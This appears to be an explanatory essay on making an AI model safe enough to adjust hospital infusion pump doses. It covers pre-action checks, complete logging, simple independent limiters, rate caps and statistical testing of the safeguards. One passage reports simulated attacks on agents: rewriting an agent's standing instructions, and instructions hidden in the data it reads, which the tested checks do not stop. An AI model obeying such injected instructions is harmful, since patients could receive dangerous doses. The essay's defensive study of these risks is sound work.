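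International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors found in 1992 that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples, and the agency reported the discrepancy to the United Nations Security Council in 1993. The response didn't stop North Korea from testing a nuclear bomb in 2006.

A single wrong dose from an infusion pump can kill, but some uses of AI cause serious harm mainly when errors accumulate. Suppose a health service uses a model to schedule eye examinations for people with diabetes. One wrong date would rarely matter, and doctors might know roughly how many late examinations would lead to people losing their sight. Auditing a sample of appointments each month could be enough if it found errors on that scale while there was still time to call patients in.

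### Acting before the harm

For the pumps, any safeguard has to work before the drug reaches the patient. The provider could attach a proof or an attestation to each adjustment, and the pump could refuse adjustments without one. Nguyen and Husain's comparison of agents with their approved versions is a less demanding way to check in advance. The comparison, together with checks on identity and on whether the agent may take each action, added about 174 microseconds per request, which is fast enough for most pumps. Across their 14 simulated attacks, the share stopped rose from 43 to 84 per cent.

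The design stopped every attempt to rewrite an agent's standing instructions, but it doesn't defend against instructions hidden in the data that the agent reads. An attacker who can choose the method will use one that still works, so the average understates the importance of the remaining 16 per cent. For adjustments that the check blocks, a hospital would also need a fallback, such as keeping the pump at its last safe setting and calling a nurse.

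A complete log can't save the first victim, but it can help protect others. If investigators discover that the model misreads newborns' weights, they can use the full record to identify every baby whose pump it adjusted, and doctors can examine those babies the same day. With a random 1 per cent of the records, investigators would identify very few of them. The log also records dangerous adjustments that something else stopped, which provide warnings without harm to patients.

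Independent safeguards don't rely on the model being right. FAA guidance requires aircraft makers to assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that the failure isn't catastrophic. Multiple failures count as one unless someone can show that they are independent. By that rule, a pharmacist and a pump that both rely on the same wrongly entered patient weight would count as one safeguard.

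*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to reduce the problem of shared mistakes by pairing a complex system with one so simple that it may contain no faults. For the pumps, the simple system could be a limiter that compares each dose with a fixed maximum for the drug and the patient's weight. Suppose the model sends a dangerous dose one time in 1,000, and the limiter has a one in 1,000 chance of containing any fault. A dangerous dose reaches a patient only if the model sends one and the limiter is faulty. Whether the limiter contains a fault doesn't vary from patient to patient, so the model's difficulty with a particular patient doesn't make a fault in the limiter more likely. Multiplying the two chances gives a risk of at most one in a million.

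This still requires good reason to believe that the limiter is almost certainly perfect. Inspection or mathematical proof might provide it, because the program is short. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings rather than to the real ones. A correctly written limiter will allow a fatal dose if its table of maximum doses is wrong. It also won't prevent a dose that is too low.

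The hospital could also restrict what the model may do. If each adjustment can change a pump's rate by at most 10 per cent, no single adjustment is likely to kill a patient. Eight increases in a row could more than double the dose, so the limit should also cover the total change in an hour. Such restrictions make the required reliability easier to demonstrate. On the FAA's scale, reducing the worst result of a failure from catastrophic to major raises the permitted failure rate 10,000 times, from one in a billion flight hours to one in 100,000. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends a similar approach, designing a system so that its reliability doesn't directly depend on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

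These restrictions keep the model from responding fully to an emergency, because it can't make large changes. The hospital could let a doctor override the limit, but the doctor would then be part of the safety system, so the hospital would have to test how well doctors use the override.

### Evidence that the safeguards are enough

Testing the safeguards separately can take far fewer cases than waiting for the whole system to fail. The chance that an adjustment harms a patient is the chance that the model sends a dangerous one, multiplied by the chance that the safeguards let it through.

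Suppose experts review 4,600 adjustments that the approved model proposed for a random sample of past cases, and find none dangerous. The hospital then sends 4,600 dangerous adjustments to a test copy of the pumps, and the safeguards stop them all. The first result supports the conclusion that at most one in 1,000 proposed adjustments is dangerous, and the second that the safeguards miss at most one in 1,000 dangerous adjustments, each with 99 per cent confidence. Together they support a limit of one harmful adjustment in a million, with at least 98 per cent confidence. This takes 9,200 tests instead of 4.6 million.

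This calculation works even if the safeguards aren't independent of the model, because the second test measures how they handle dangerous adjustments. But the test errors must resemble real ones. If the hospital tests only doses that are 100 times too high, it won't learn whether the safeguards catch a dose that looks normal but is fatal for a patient with kidney failure. The model's own past mistakes would be better test cases than invented ones. People who act as safeguards shouldn't know which adjustments are tests, since they would probably be more careful than usual if they did.

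Evidence about which model is running matters here because the experts' review covers only the approved model. If 500 clean replays are the only evidence against substitution, up to 0.9 per cent of adjustments could come from a model that nobody has reviewed. In the worst case, all of those would be dangerous, raising the limit on dangerous adjustments from one in 1,000 to about one in 100, and the limit on harmful ones from one in a million to one in 100,000. With 4,600 clean replays, the limit on harmful adjustments would be about two in a million. These figures assume that replay never misses a wrong model, that the safeguards work equally well on the wrong model's errors, and that the wrong model doesn't appear mainly in cases the auditor hasn't sampled. Checking the model before every adjustment would be better.

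If one adjustment in a million is harmful, a hospital whose model makes 8.8 million adjustments a year could still see about nine harmful ones. Reducing the rate to one in a billion would take another safeguard that stops 999 in 1,000 of the harmful adjustments that the existing safeguards miss. Testing that safeguard would take thousands of realistic examples of such adjustments, which would be very hard to find. For rates that low, the hospital would have to rely on a limiter simple enough to prove correct, or on restrictions that make a fatal adjustment impossible.

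The FAA doesn't accept a calculated rate alone as sufficient evidence. The hospital should also disable each safeguard in turn in the test copy and see whether one error can then reach a patient. It should count how often the safeguards block correct adjustments, and rehearse what staff do when that happens. After any change to the model, the pumps or the safeguards, it would have to repeat the tests that the change could affect. Running the model alongside the nurses for a month, without letting it control the pumps, would also show whether real cases resemble the test cases.
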